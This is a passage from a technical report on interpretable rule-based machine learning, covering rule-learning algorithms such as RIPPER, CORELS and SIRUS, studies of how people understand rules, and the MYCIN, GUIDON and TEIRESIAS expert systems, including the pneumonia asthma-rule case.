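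The eight rules given at the start of the report are enough, and the others cannot replace them. For example, the only correct rules that cover the input 001000 are "00 1###" and narrower versions of it. A program that starts with "0# 11##" therefore still needs four more rules for output 1, and ends up with five unless it later deletes the first.

Someone who treats "0# 11##" as the explanation of the data would wrongly conclude that the second data bit matters when the address is 00. The rule states a sufficient condition for output 1, but it does not show which of its tests the function uses. For the input 001100, both rules apply, and a reader would get a different reason from each. More data would not resolve this, because the program has already classified every possible input correctly.

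Exact ties are rarer in real data, but near-ties have a similar effect. *Technical Note*, a paper on the stability of learned models, describes two attributes that are almost equally informative, so which one ranks first depends on the training sample. The learned decision tree then changes from one sample to the next, even though the process that generated the data has not changed. Similarly, a program learning the multiplexer that has reached "0# 1###" will choose "0# 11##" if the example 001000 is missing from its training data, and "00 1###" if 011100 is missing.

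### Pruning and revising

Training data also contain mistakes, and a program that adds tests until a rule covers no negative examples will fit those mistakes too. Suppose someone mislabels 001011 as 0. The rule "00 1###" then covers seven positives and one negative, so the program adds a fourth test and might end with "00 11##", which covers only four inputs.

To counter this, RIPPER randomly divides the training examples into a growing set and a pruning set. It grows a rule on the growing set, then tries deleting tests, starting with the last one added. According to *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022), RIPPER maximises the score (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives that the rule covers in the pruning set. If the pruning set contains no such mistake, "00 11##" and "00 1###" both score 1, so RIPPER can delete the fourth test. Deleting another test gives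 "0# 1###", which covers three positives for every negative and scores about 0.5.

This score depends only on the share of positives among the examples a rule covers, so a rule that covers a single positive scores 1, while one that covers 99 positives and one negative scores 0.98. RIPPER therefore also computes a description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and the examples they get wrong. A rule that corrects very few examples takes more bits to write down than it saves.

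After building the set, RIPPER revisits each rule. It grows and prunes two alternatives, one from scratch and one starting from the existing rule, and checks whether either would improve the set as a whole. This can repair some bad early choices, but RIPPER still changes only one rule at a time. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) lists failure to cover the whole search space and slow processing of very large datasets among the main weaknesses of sequential covering.

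### Scoring the whole model

Other programs score complete models and include size in the score. They often begin by collecting candidate conditions that have few enough tests and match enough examples. CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced, then looks for the rule list d that minimises

R(d) = (number of misclassified training examples) / N + λK

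where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of rules before the default. If the user sets the penalty λ to 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the examples. On its own, the default "###### gives 1" is wrong for half of the multiplexer's inputs. Each of the four rules before it in the five-rule list corrects another eight inputs, or 12.5%, so all four are worth their cost, and the list scores 0.04. Written as a list, the eight-rule version would score 0.07 or 0.08. The objective therefore prefers the list whose last line is misleading when read alone.

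The penalty depends only on the number of rules. A rule with five tests adds as much to the penalty as a rule with one, though the user can limit the length of the conditions. The penalty also doesn't account for the hidden context that a reader has to remember from one rule to the next.

CORELS starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time, but unlike a greedy program, it keeps alternatives until it can rule them out. For each partial list, it computes a lower bound on the score of every extension: the share of examples the list already misclassifies, plus λ times the number of rules. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.20 and λ is 0.01. A partial list of two rules that already misclassifies 19% of the examples has a lower bound of 0.21, so CORELS discards it and all its extensions. It also discards rules that match too few examples to offset the λ each rule adds to the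 score. If several partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, it extends only the most accurate.

When no partial lists remain, the best complete list is certain to be optimal. With hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, Angelino and colleagues usually found the optimal list within seconds and could prove it optimal within about ten minutes. Their list for predicting reoffending within two years gives "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It gives "no" for everyone else.

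The certificate holds only for the training data, candidates and value of λ used. Other lists may be as good or nearly as good, and *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the near-optimal ones. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are not causal models and cannot be used to make policy.

*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents Bayesian Rule Lists, which use a prior probability instead of a penalty to keep rule lists short. The user states roughly how many rules to expect and how many tests per rule. From these numbers, the program assigns a prior probability to every possible list, using Poisson distributions, which give low probability to numbers far above the expected one. It then multiplies each list's prior by the probability that the list gives to the training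 labels.

The number of candidate conditions also affects the prior. If the user expects three rules, adding a fourth multiplies the prior by 3/4. The prior also spreads its probability evenly over all candidate conditions of the same length, so if there are 1,000 of them, choosing one multiplies the prior by about another 1/1,000. To outweigh both factors, the fourth rule must make the labels more than 1,300 times as probable, which is a much stricter requirement than the user's "about three rules" suggests.

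The program searches for rule lists by randomly adding, removing or moving rules, so it can report many lists with their probabilities. Letham and colleagues present one list that predicts survival on the Titanic and call it "possibly one of many such lists".

Interpretable decision sets, which Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec introduced in 2016, are unordered sets of rules. Their objective favours correct answers, few rules, short conditions and little overlap between rules. This is closer than size alone to what makes a rule set easy to read, but someone has to decide how much each part should count. Size remains a popular measure because, as Atzmueller and colleagues note, a program can compute it directly and optimise it during learning. They add that very simple explanations can be less convincing than more complex ones.

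### From soft weights to crisp rules

Some rule learners train the way neural networks do, by adjusting numbers in small steps. A test is either in a rule or not, so these programs train a soft version of the rule, in which each possible test has an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. In one common form, the soft rule's output is the product of 1 − w over all the tests that the input fails, where w is each test's weight. Failing a test with weight 1 makes the output 0, as in an ordinary rule, and failing a test with weight 0 has no effect. After training, the program rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and prints the tests with weight 1.

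Rounding can change a rule's answers. Suppose a soft rule for the multiplexer gives a weight of 0.9 to both "first address bit is 0" and "first data bit is 1", and a weight of 0.45 to both "second address bit is 0" and "second data bit is 1". An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | Soft output | Soft answer | Answer after rounding at 0.5 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 11## | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
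| 00 10## | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 11## | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 10## | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All other inputs fail a test with weight 0.9 and get at most 0.1, so the soft rule is right whenever it gives 1. Rounding at 0.5 removes the two weaker tests and leaves "0# 1###", which is wrong for four inputs. Rounding at 0.4 keeps both and gives "00 11##", which is never wrong but misses eight of the twelve inputs that the soft rule covered. The soft rule requires either the second address bit to be 0 or the second data bit to be 1, and no single crisp rule in this notation can express that. Expressing it takes two rules, "00 1###" and "0# 11##", which are the two that the greedy search had to choose between.

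One remedy is a penalty that pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 during training. Another is to compute answers with rounded weights during training, but adjust the unrounded weights as if no rounding had happened. Training then scores the same rules that are printed, but the adjustments are only approximately right. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* considers neural rule learners competitive with the older methods, but notes that they are sensitive to their settings, need a lot of computing power and may fail to converge. Accuracy measured after rounding shows how reliable the printed rules are, while the soft model's accuracy may be higher.

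### How much the rules change with the data

Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, measured how much learned rules change when the training data change slightly. They divided each dataset into ten parts and trained each program ten times, leaving out a different part each time, so any two training sets shared about 89% of their examples. They calculated the stability of two rule sets as twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both. For example, two sets of ten rules that share four have a stability of 0.4.

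The medians below come from their results on 19 public datasets (18 for Bayesian Rule Lists):

| Program | How it finds rules | Median stability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | Sequential covering | 0.32 | 0.04–0.84 |
| CART | Greedy decision tree, rewritten as rules | 0.46 | 0.21–1.00 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules from many trees | 0.29 | 0.09–0.69 |
| Bayesian Rule Lists | Search over whole lists | 0.73 | 0.19–0.94 |
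| SIRUS | Most frequent rules from many trees | 0.73 | 0.55–0.87 |

Typically, only about a third of RIPPER's rules stayed the same when about one in nine training examples changed. Bayesian Rule Lists were much more stable, though Bénard and colleagues found them less accurate than SIRUS.

These figures come from comparing the text of the rules, which can make the programs look better or worse than they are. Bénard and colleagues first divided every continuous quantity into ten ranges. Without this step, two trees would almost never choose the same cut-off, and their stability would be close to zero. But the measure counts "age under 40" and "age under 45" as different rules, although a reader might draw the same conclusion from both. Comparing predictions instead would miss some real changes. If two attributes nearly always occur together, two models can use different ones and still agree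 on almost every case, as *Technical Note* points out.

SIRUS, which Bénard and colleagues developed, selects rules for stability. It grows thousands of decision trees on random samples of the data and keeps the rules that appear in them most often. This also keeps the rules short. With 100 attributes and ten cut-offs for each, there are about a thousand possible rules with one test, a million with two and ten billion with three, so a particular three-test rule rarely appears often enough to be kept. On the Titanic data, SIRUS returned seven rules, of which five or six typically reappeared when the training data changed. But each rule gives one probability if its condition holds and another if it does not, so a reader has to average the seven probabilities to get a prediction.

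Choosing rules only for their stability can reduce accuracy. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) sets a minimum for the total frequency of the chosen rules and a maximum for their number, then looks for the most accurate combination within those limits. In one example, each method built a set of nine rules from each of five samples of the same dataset, and the sets were compared on R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. RuleFit had no rules that appeared in all five sets and an R² of 0.85, SIRUS had two such rules and an R² of 0.74, and MOSS had four and an R² of 0.83. In tests on 30 datasets, a version of MOSS that puts more weight on stability had an R² about 2% lower on average than FIRE, a program that selects rules for accuracy and small size, but its stability was 190% higher.

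Finding the same rules each time matters most when people use them to learn about the world. Liu and Mazumder applied FIRE and MOSS to data from 18,000 seabird samples to find out what determines a bird's position in the food chain. FIRE reached an R² of 0.59, but none of its rules recurred in every repetition of the analysis, so a biologist would have had different rules to interpret each time. MOSS reached 0.57 with five recurring rules, one of which placed seabirds in American Samoa higher in the food chain.

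A rule that recurs is less likely to be an accident of the sample, but other rules may also be correct. For example, given all 64 multiplexer inputs, a greedy program that always breaks ties in favour of data bits would return "0# 11##" as its first rule every time.

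## What people can and cannot learn by reading a rule set

People may read a rule set to predict its output for one case, trace why it gave that output, find out what would change the output, or describe how the model works as a whole. Researchers have tested these tasks separately, and people who manage one often fail at another.

### Predicting an output and changing it

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two kinds of explanation in an online experiment with 340 people. They trained small neural networks to classify wines as low or high quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each task. They then approximated each network with a decision tree with two or three levels of tests (the "rules") and with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results (the "weights"). Some participants saw only the tree,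 some only the linear model, and some a random mix of both.

Each participant first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others. In another 40 trials, they had to change one feature of a case to flip the network's output. Guessing would give 50% on the first task. The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would score about 90%.

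| Task | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: predict, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predict, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: change the output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

When people who had learned from the tree could no longer see it, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference for people who had learned from them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to remember than to read. They attribute the tree's advantage on mushrooms partly to the features having less linear effects in that data, and partly to the tree being slightly smaller.

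Participants with the tree did poorly at changing the network's output partly because that output may change at different values from the tree's thresholds. Suppose the tree tests whether a wine has more than 11% alcohol, but the network's output for this wine changes at 11.4%. Raising the alcohol from 10.8% to 11.1% then changes the tree's output but not the network's. Participants with the tree tended to make small changes, and when Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the task, larger changes succeeded more often. If the tree were the model itself, crossing a threshold would at least lead to the branch the reader expected.

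The participants were also better readers than average, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test at the start.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

Accurate predictions do not show that a person knows the rule. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions and then described its decision rule in their own words. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. Most of the people who described the rule correctly (12 of 14) also reached 80%. The researchers treat these counts as exploratory.

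The 6-bit multiplexer shows how this can happen. Someone who thinks that addresses 2 and 3 both select the third data bit has misunderstood the function, but would still give the right output for all 48 inputs with addresses 0, 1 and 2 and for half of the 16 inputs with address 3. That is 56 of 64 inputs, or 87.5%.

### What slows readers down

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reviews earlier experiments on model size. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people who used larger models answered questions less accurately, took longer and felt less confident, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. Whether the participants knew anything about the subject of the data is unclear. Piltaver and colleagues later found a clear relationship between size and difficulty for decision trees.

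A rule set can grow in several ways, and some slow readers down more than others. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments in which people used explanations of varying complexity. Extra lines slowed them down the most. Longer lines and new concepts also slowed them down, while repeating a variable in several lines had a smaller effect. One more concept added about 3.5 times as much to the response time as one more repetition in one set of estimates, and about 2.2 times as much in the other. Accuracy hardly changed, but people were less satisfied with the more complex explanations.

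These results give some support to learning programs such as CORELS, which penalise each additional rule. They are less favourable to another common idea, naming a combination of tests that occurs in many rules. For example, a medical rule set could define "flu-like illness" as "fever and cough" and then use the name. The name shortens the lines but gives the reader one more idea to learn and look up. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) states the hypothesis that such names would save readers time compared with long lines that repeat the same tests, but in the 2018 results explicit names consistently made people slower.

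There is less evidence on whether people understand unordered rule sets better than rule lists. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and colleagues, who argue that sets are more interpretable because a reader can read each rule separately. That argument holds only if the rules do not conflict.

### Learning a skill from rules

A stricter test of understanding is whether people perform a task better after studying rules that a program has learned. The early AI researcher Donald Michie called machine learning that passes this test "ultra-strong". *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2018, when people classified new examples more accurately after seeing learned logical rules.

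Ai and colleagues then looked for cases in which rules do harm. Their program learned a strategy for noughts and crosses, using the idea of a pair, which is a line with two of a player's marks and an empty third square. Its rules cover positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves:

- One move: complete a line.
- Two moves: make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent none. The opponent can't win at once and can block only one pair.
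- Three moves: make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that a reply by the opponent removes the pair but leaves a position you can win in two moves.

Trials with university students, schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played noughts and crosses well, and the schoolchildren struggled with the amount of information. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players occupy territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

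One experiment compared two groups of 29 online workers with middling scores on a first test. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves, but only one group received explanations based on the learned rules. On a second test, the group with explanations did better on two-move positions (p = 0.028) but no better on one-move positions. Its performance on three-move positions fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

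Ai and colleagues explain this by saying that a helpful rule must be short enough to remember and take less mental effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The two-move rule meets both conditions, since counting pairs saves the player from imagining the opponent's replies. The one-move rule is easy to remember but saves no effort. The three-move rule has seven parts when written out in full, and the researchers think people remembered only some of the parts, which could leave people worse off than if they had used their own methods.

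The explanation fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on memory from written answers by participants in the same experiments, and they tested it on one game. Those answers also show that people could put little of a strategy into words. Among online workers who had received explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move play were clear and complete, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. Nobody described three-move play clearly and completely.

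### Convincing rules and understood rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues separate two properties that people often group together as "interpretability". A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A model that always predicts the most common output is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

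Shorter rules take less time to apply, but they may be less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two lists of rules that identify poisonous mushrooms. One list begins with the rule "if the odour is foul, it is poisonous", which covers 2,160 mushrooms in the data without error. The other begins with a rule that requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 mushrooms, also without error. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect the second list to look more convincing, even though its first rule takes five checks instead of one.

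To test this, they showed online workers 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The two rules usually covered similar numbers of cases with similar accuracy but differed in length. The workers gave 1,002 judgments. The table shows the correlation between length and plausibility, measured with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that workers tended to find longer rules more plausible.

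| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects, and they preferred longer ones on two. However, the strongest effect comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the participants weren't experts.

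Some participants may have misread the word "and". In everyday language, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that an extra test makes it apply to more cases, when it can only exclude some. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with screening questions in which one rule contained tests that could not both hold. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28). But with the screening questions, the share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways too.

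In a third experiment, people also saw how often each rule had been right. One rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, and it was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another covered only English-language films released in 2010, and it was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, chance could easily shift the second figure by seven percentage points, so the difference between the two means nothing. Across the film rules, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. A reader may understand what a rule predicts and still trust it for a poor reason.

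Whether people find a model acceptable also depends on what they know. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students judged larger models easier to understand on employment data, a subject they were expected to know, but harder on data about contact lenses. In another study, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed a weight for every attribute.

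People can prefer different presentations of a model even when they understand them equally well, so their preferences can be a misleading guide to comprehension. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of presenting models for loans and fraud detection: a shortened equation and three simpler forms. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Finance and risk professionals chose a "directional" rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose points-based forms in 72% of theirs.

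### What MYCIN could explain

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN answered questions about its own reasoning. When MYCIN asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In one consultation, the doctor typed WHY when asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and listed three facts it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then printed the rest of the rule. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence (certainty factor 0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

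A second WHY moved up one level in the chain of reasoning, and MYCIN responded that the category was needed to determine the organism's identity. The HOW command moved down the chain. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had determined the organism's use of oxygen, it displayed the rule it had applied and the certainty factors. When the doctor asked about the gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question.

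MYCIN produced these answers from a record of the consultation, arranged as a tree of goals. For each goal, the record listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which part of its condition had failed. MYCIN went up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW, and a separate procedure translated the rules into English. The printed rules were therefore the ones MYCIN used, whereas the trees in the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues only approximated a network. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

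### The reason behind a rule

William Clancey tried to use these explanations to teach medical students. He built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules and found that they lacked much of what a student needs. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, which first appeared in 1983, gives this rule as an example:

"If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

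Anyone can read this rule and apply it correctly, but it does not include the reason for it. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to the minerals in growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN contained none of these causal steps, so if a doctor had asked why age mattered, MYCIN could only have shown the rule that used the patient's age.

Knowing the reason for a rule helps people decide when to make an exception. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the best treatment, a doctor who knows that the rule against it is meant to prevent discoloured teeth may decide to prescribe it anyway. Someone who knows only the rule has no basis for this decision. Knowing the reason also helps students remember the rule.

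Clancey found that doctors often could not justify rules that they believed and followed, or did so only slowly and tentatively, so the missing reason was not simply an oversight. In routine cases, doctors do not need the intermediate steps, because these are the same for each patient. It is also unclear how much explanation to add to a rule. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go as far as the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that most people are satisfied once an explanation connects the rule to something familiar, such as the general principle that doctors avoid drugs with harmful side effects.

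He wrote a program that did this for 40 of MYCIN's rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to pneumococcal meningitis, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that these bacteria normally live in the mouth and throat and can travel from the lungs through the blood.

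An explanation can also satisfy people even if it is false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking that bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid.

Clancey studied rules written by experts, whom he could ask for explanations, but a rule learned from data has no author to ask. If a program had learned the tetracycline rule from hospital records, it would have found only that doctors rarely give the drug to young children, and someone would have had to discover the reason separately.

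### Strategy hidden in the order of tests

Clancey's second criticism concerns knowledge that was in the rules but that readers could not recognise. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism has five tests:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five tests hold, there is some evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The order of the tests makes no logical difference, but it determines what MYCIN investigates first, because MYCIN works backwards from its goals. It establishes that the patient has meningitis, then checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then looks for specific bacteria. This is a sensible diagnostic plan that moves from general categories to specific ones, but it is not written in any rule, and MYCIN could not explain why it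 asked about meningitis first.

The fourth test, which checks that the patient is over 17, also has a hidden purpose. It prevents MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A reader could easily mistake the test for medical evidence and conclude that this infection is more likely in people over 17.

Some of the order of MYCIN's rules also had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroid treatment because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student reading the printed rules could not tell which parts of the order reflected medical strategy and which were accidental.

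Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states its strategy in separate rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". They had to consult the people who wrote the original rules for many hours to work out what individual tests were for. Clancey also acknowledged that MYCIN had solved its medical problems well without stating its strategy separately, and that he had been able to examine and improve the knowledge in its rules because they were explicit.

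### The cost of finding a sufficient reason

Most learned classifiers don't request more information while making a decision, so the order of tests within a rule doesn't hide a strategy for gathering it. A reader who traces a decision can still be misled about which tests mattered. A set of facts about a case is a sufficient reason for the output if every case that shares those facts gets the same output. In a decision tree, the path to an output is always a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary tests. Siala and colleagues cite a proof that there is no limit to how many unnecessary tests a path can include.

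For example, suppose a boiler must shut down if any of ten sensors reports a fault, and a decision tree checks the sensors one after another. If only the tenth reports a fault, the path contains ten tests, though the tenth alone is enough to justify the shutdown. With 100 sensors, 99 tests could be unnecessary. Ten unordered rules, such as "if sensor 10 reports a fault, shut down", avoid these extra tests because each rule checks only one sensor.

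A program can easily remove unnecessary tests from a path through a decision tree. It drops one test at a time and checks whether the results of the remaining tests still rule out every branch with a different output. If they do not, it puts the test back. Each check requires only one pass through the tree.

The result can depend on which facts the program drops first. For example, suppose a tree tests the multiplexer's two address bits and then the selected data bit, and the input is 001111. If the program starts with all six digits and drops the address bits first, it ends with the four data bits, which give the rule "## 1111". If it drops the last three data bits first, it ends with the two address bits and the first data bit, which give the rule "00 1###". Both rules are maximally general, but the second is shorter.

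Finding the shortest sufficient reason is harder. Every branch with a different output must conflict with at least one fact in the reason, and the program has to find the smallest set of facts that meets this condition. This is a form of the hitting set problem, for which no known method is fast on every large example. For a tree with only ten yes-or-no features, though, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations of facts.

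The shortest reason for a decision is easier to find in a simple points system. Suppose a bank approves a loan if an applicant has at least five points, and no fact can contribute fewer than zero. One applicant has 4 points for income, 3 for savings and 1 each for age and address. A program can add the facts from most points to fewest and stop when the total reaches five. Here it stops after income and savings, and this is the shortest reason because no single fact is worth five points.

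In a rule list, even checking whether a set of facts is enough to guarantee the output can be hard. The program has to determine whether any combination of the remaining facts could fail to match all the earlier rules and then match one with a different output. The check is easier in a tree because each branch contains all the tests that lead to it. Siala and colleagues note that earlier research had not covered formal explanations for unordered rule sets, arguably because the rules can conflict.

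A neural network can encode a rule list in its weights, so finding a sufficient reason for a network's output is, in general, at least as hard as finding one for a rule list's. Small networks are an exception because a program can run them on every input, which takes 64 runs for the multiplexer network with 33 numbers.

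## Changing a rule by hand, compared with changing a neural network

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether learned models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a paper from 2015, describe what happened. One of the programs was a rule learner, and on one of the project's datasets it produced this rule:

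"If the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of death is lower."

The rule looked wrong to anyone with medical knowledge, but it described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The data recorded outcomes after treatment, but the purpose of the project was to estimate risk before doctors decided on treatment. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

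The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability, reached 0.77. On another, with 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead at about 0.02, but their table for that dataset lists only logistic regression, at 0.843, and omits the networks. They say the rules were less accurate than the networks but give no figure for the rules on either dataset, so we can't tell how much less accurate they were.

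The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, which was plausible because the models shared the same data and logistic regression had learned it. They knew ways to repair that pattern, but they worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody had thought to look for. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

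A researcher can easily test a network for a pattern they already suspect, for example by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predictions. The rule was useful because it revealed a problem that nobody had suspected.

### What deleting the rule repairs

Deleting the asthma rule stops the model from lowering its risk estimate for asthmatic patients, but does not make the model raise that estimate. According to Caruana and colleagues, these patients have a much higher risk than others if the hospital does not admit them. The data cannot show how much higher, because hospitals usually admitted them.

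The same limit applies to logistic regression, where an expert can change the weight for asthma. Suppose the weight is −0.3 and an asthmatic patient's total score is −2.2, which gives a risk of 10%. Setting the weight to zero raises the risk to 13%, and setting it to +0.3 raises it to 17%. Anyone can calculate these effects before the change is made, but the expert has to choose the +0.3 by judgement.

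Related patterns may also remain after the deletion. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the data from the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a person can inspect and remove each term. This model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason. An asthmatic patient with chronic lung disease would therefore still get a reduced score even with the asthma term removed.

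*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports that the rule learner had produced no rules in the 1990s about these other patterns, which involved chest pain and heart disease. Its authors believe that the neural network had learned both. Someone who read the whole rule set and deleted the asthma rule could easily have concluded that the data had no other problems of this kind.

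Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. Ordinary test data cannot confirm the repair, because the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients. A model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous may therefore score worse on them than the original.

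### Tracing an error with TEIRESIAS

The asthma rule was visible in the printed rule set, but in a system that chains rules together, an expert may see only a wrong conclusion and have to find which of several hundred rules caused it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped doctors do this with MYCIN's rules. It recorded in detail what MYCIN did during a consultation and used the record to trace the error.

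In Davis's example, MYCIN has named two organisms as likely causes of an infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two others, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, are missing. The correction then proceeds in steps:

1. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong organism and displays the rule that produced it, rule 184. This rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* (a certainty factor of 0.3) if the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its category is unknown.
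2. The expert confirms that the rule is correct but says that it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have known the category. It was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have established this category and marks the test that each one failed. One rule requires an unknown gram stain, and the other an infection caught in hospital.
4. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing.
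5. The expert types a new rule in English. If the patient has a primary bacterial infection of the blood and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS misparsed the English, turning two conditions into four, and the expert corrected it. It then compared the new rule with a statistical summary of existing rules on the same topic. Rules about an organism's category that included the infection and the culture site usually also included where the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS suggested adding this test and filled in the digestive tract, the answer for the current patient, and the expert accepted the suggestion. Because the summary came from only six rules, the suggestion had little statistical weight and served as a reminder of what earlier authors had written. Davis acknowledges that the correct test might have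 been more general than the one proposed.

When TEIRESIAS ran the same case again, all three errors had disappeared. Since MYCIN now had the category, rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the category to conclude that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were likely. Adding one rule had corrected conclusions that do not appear in that rule. A mistake could spread the same way, because a wrong category would affect every rule that uses it.

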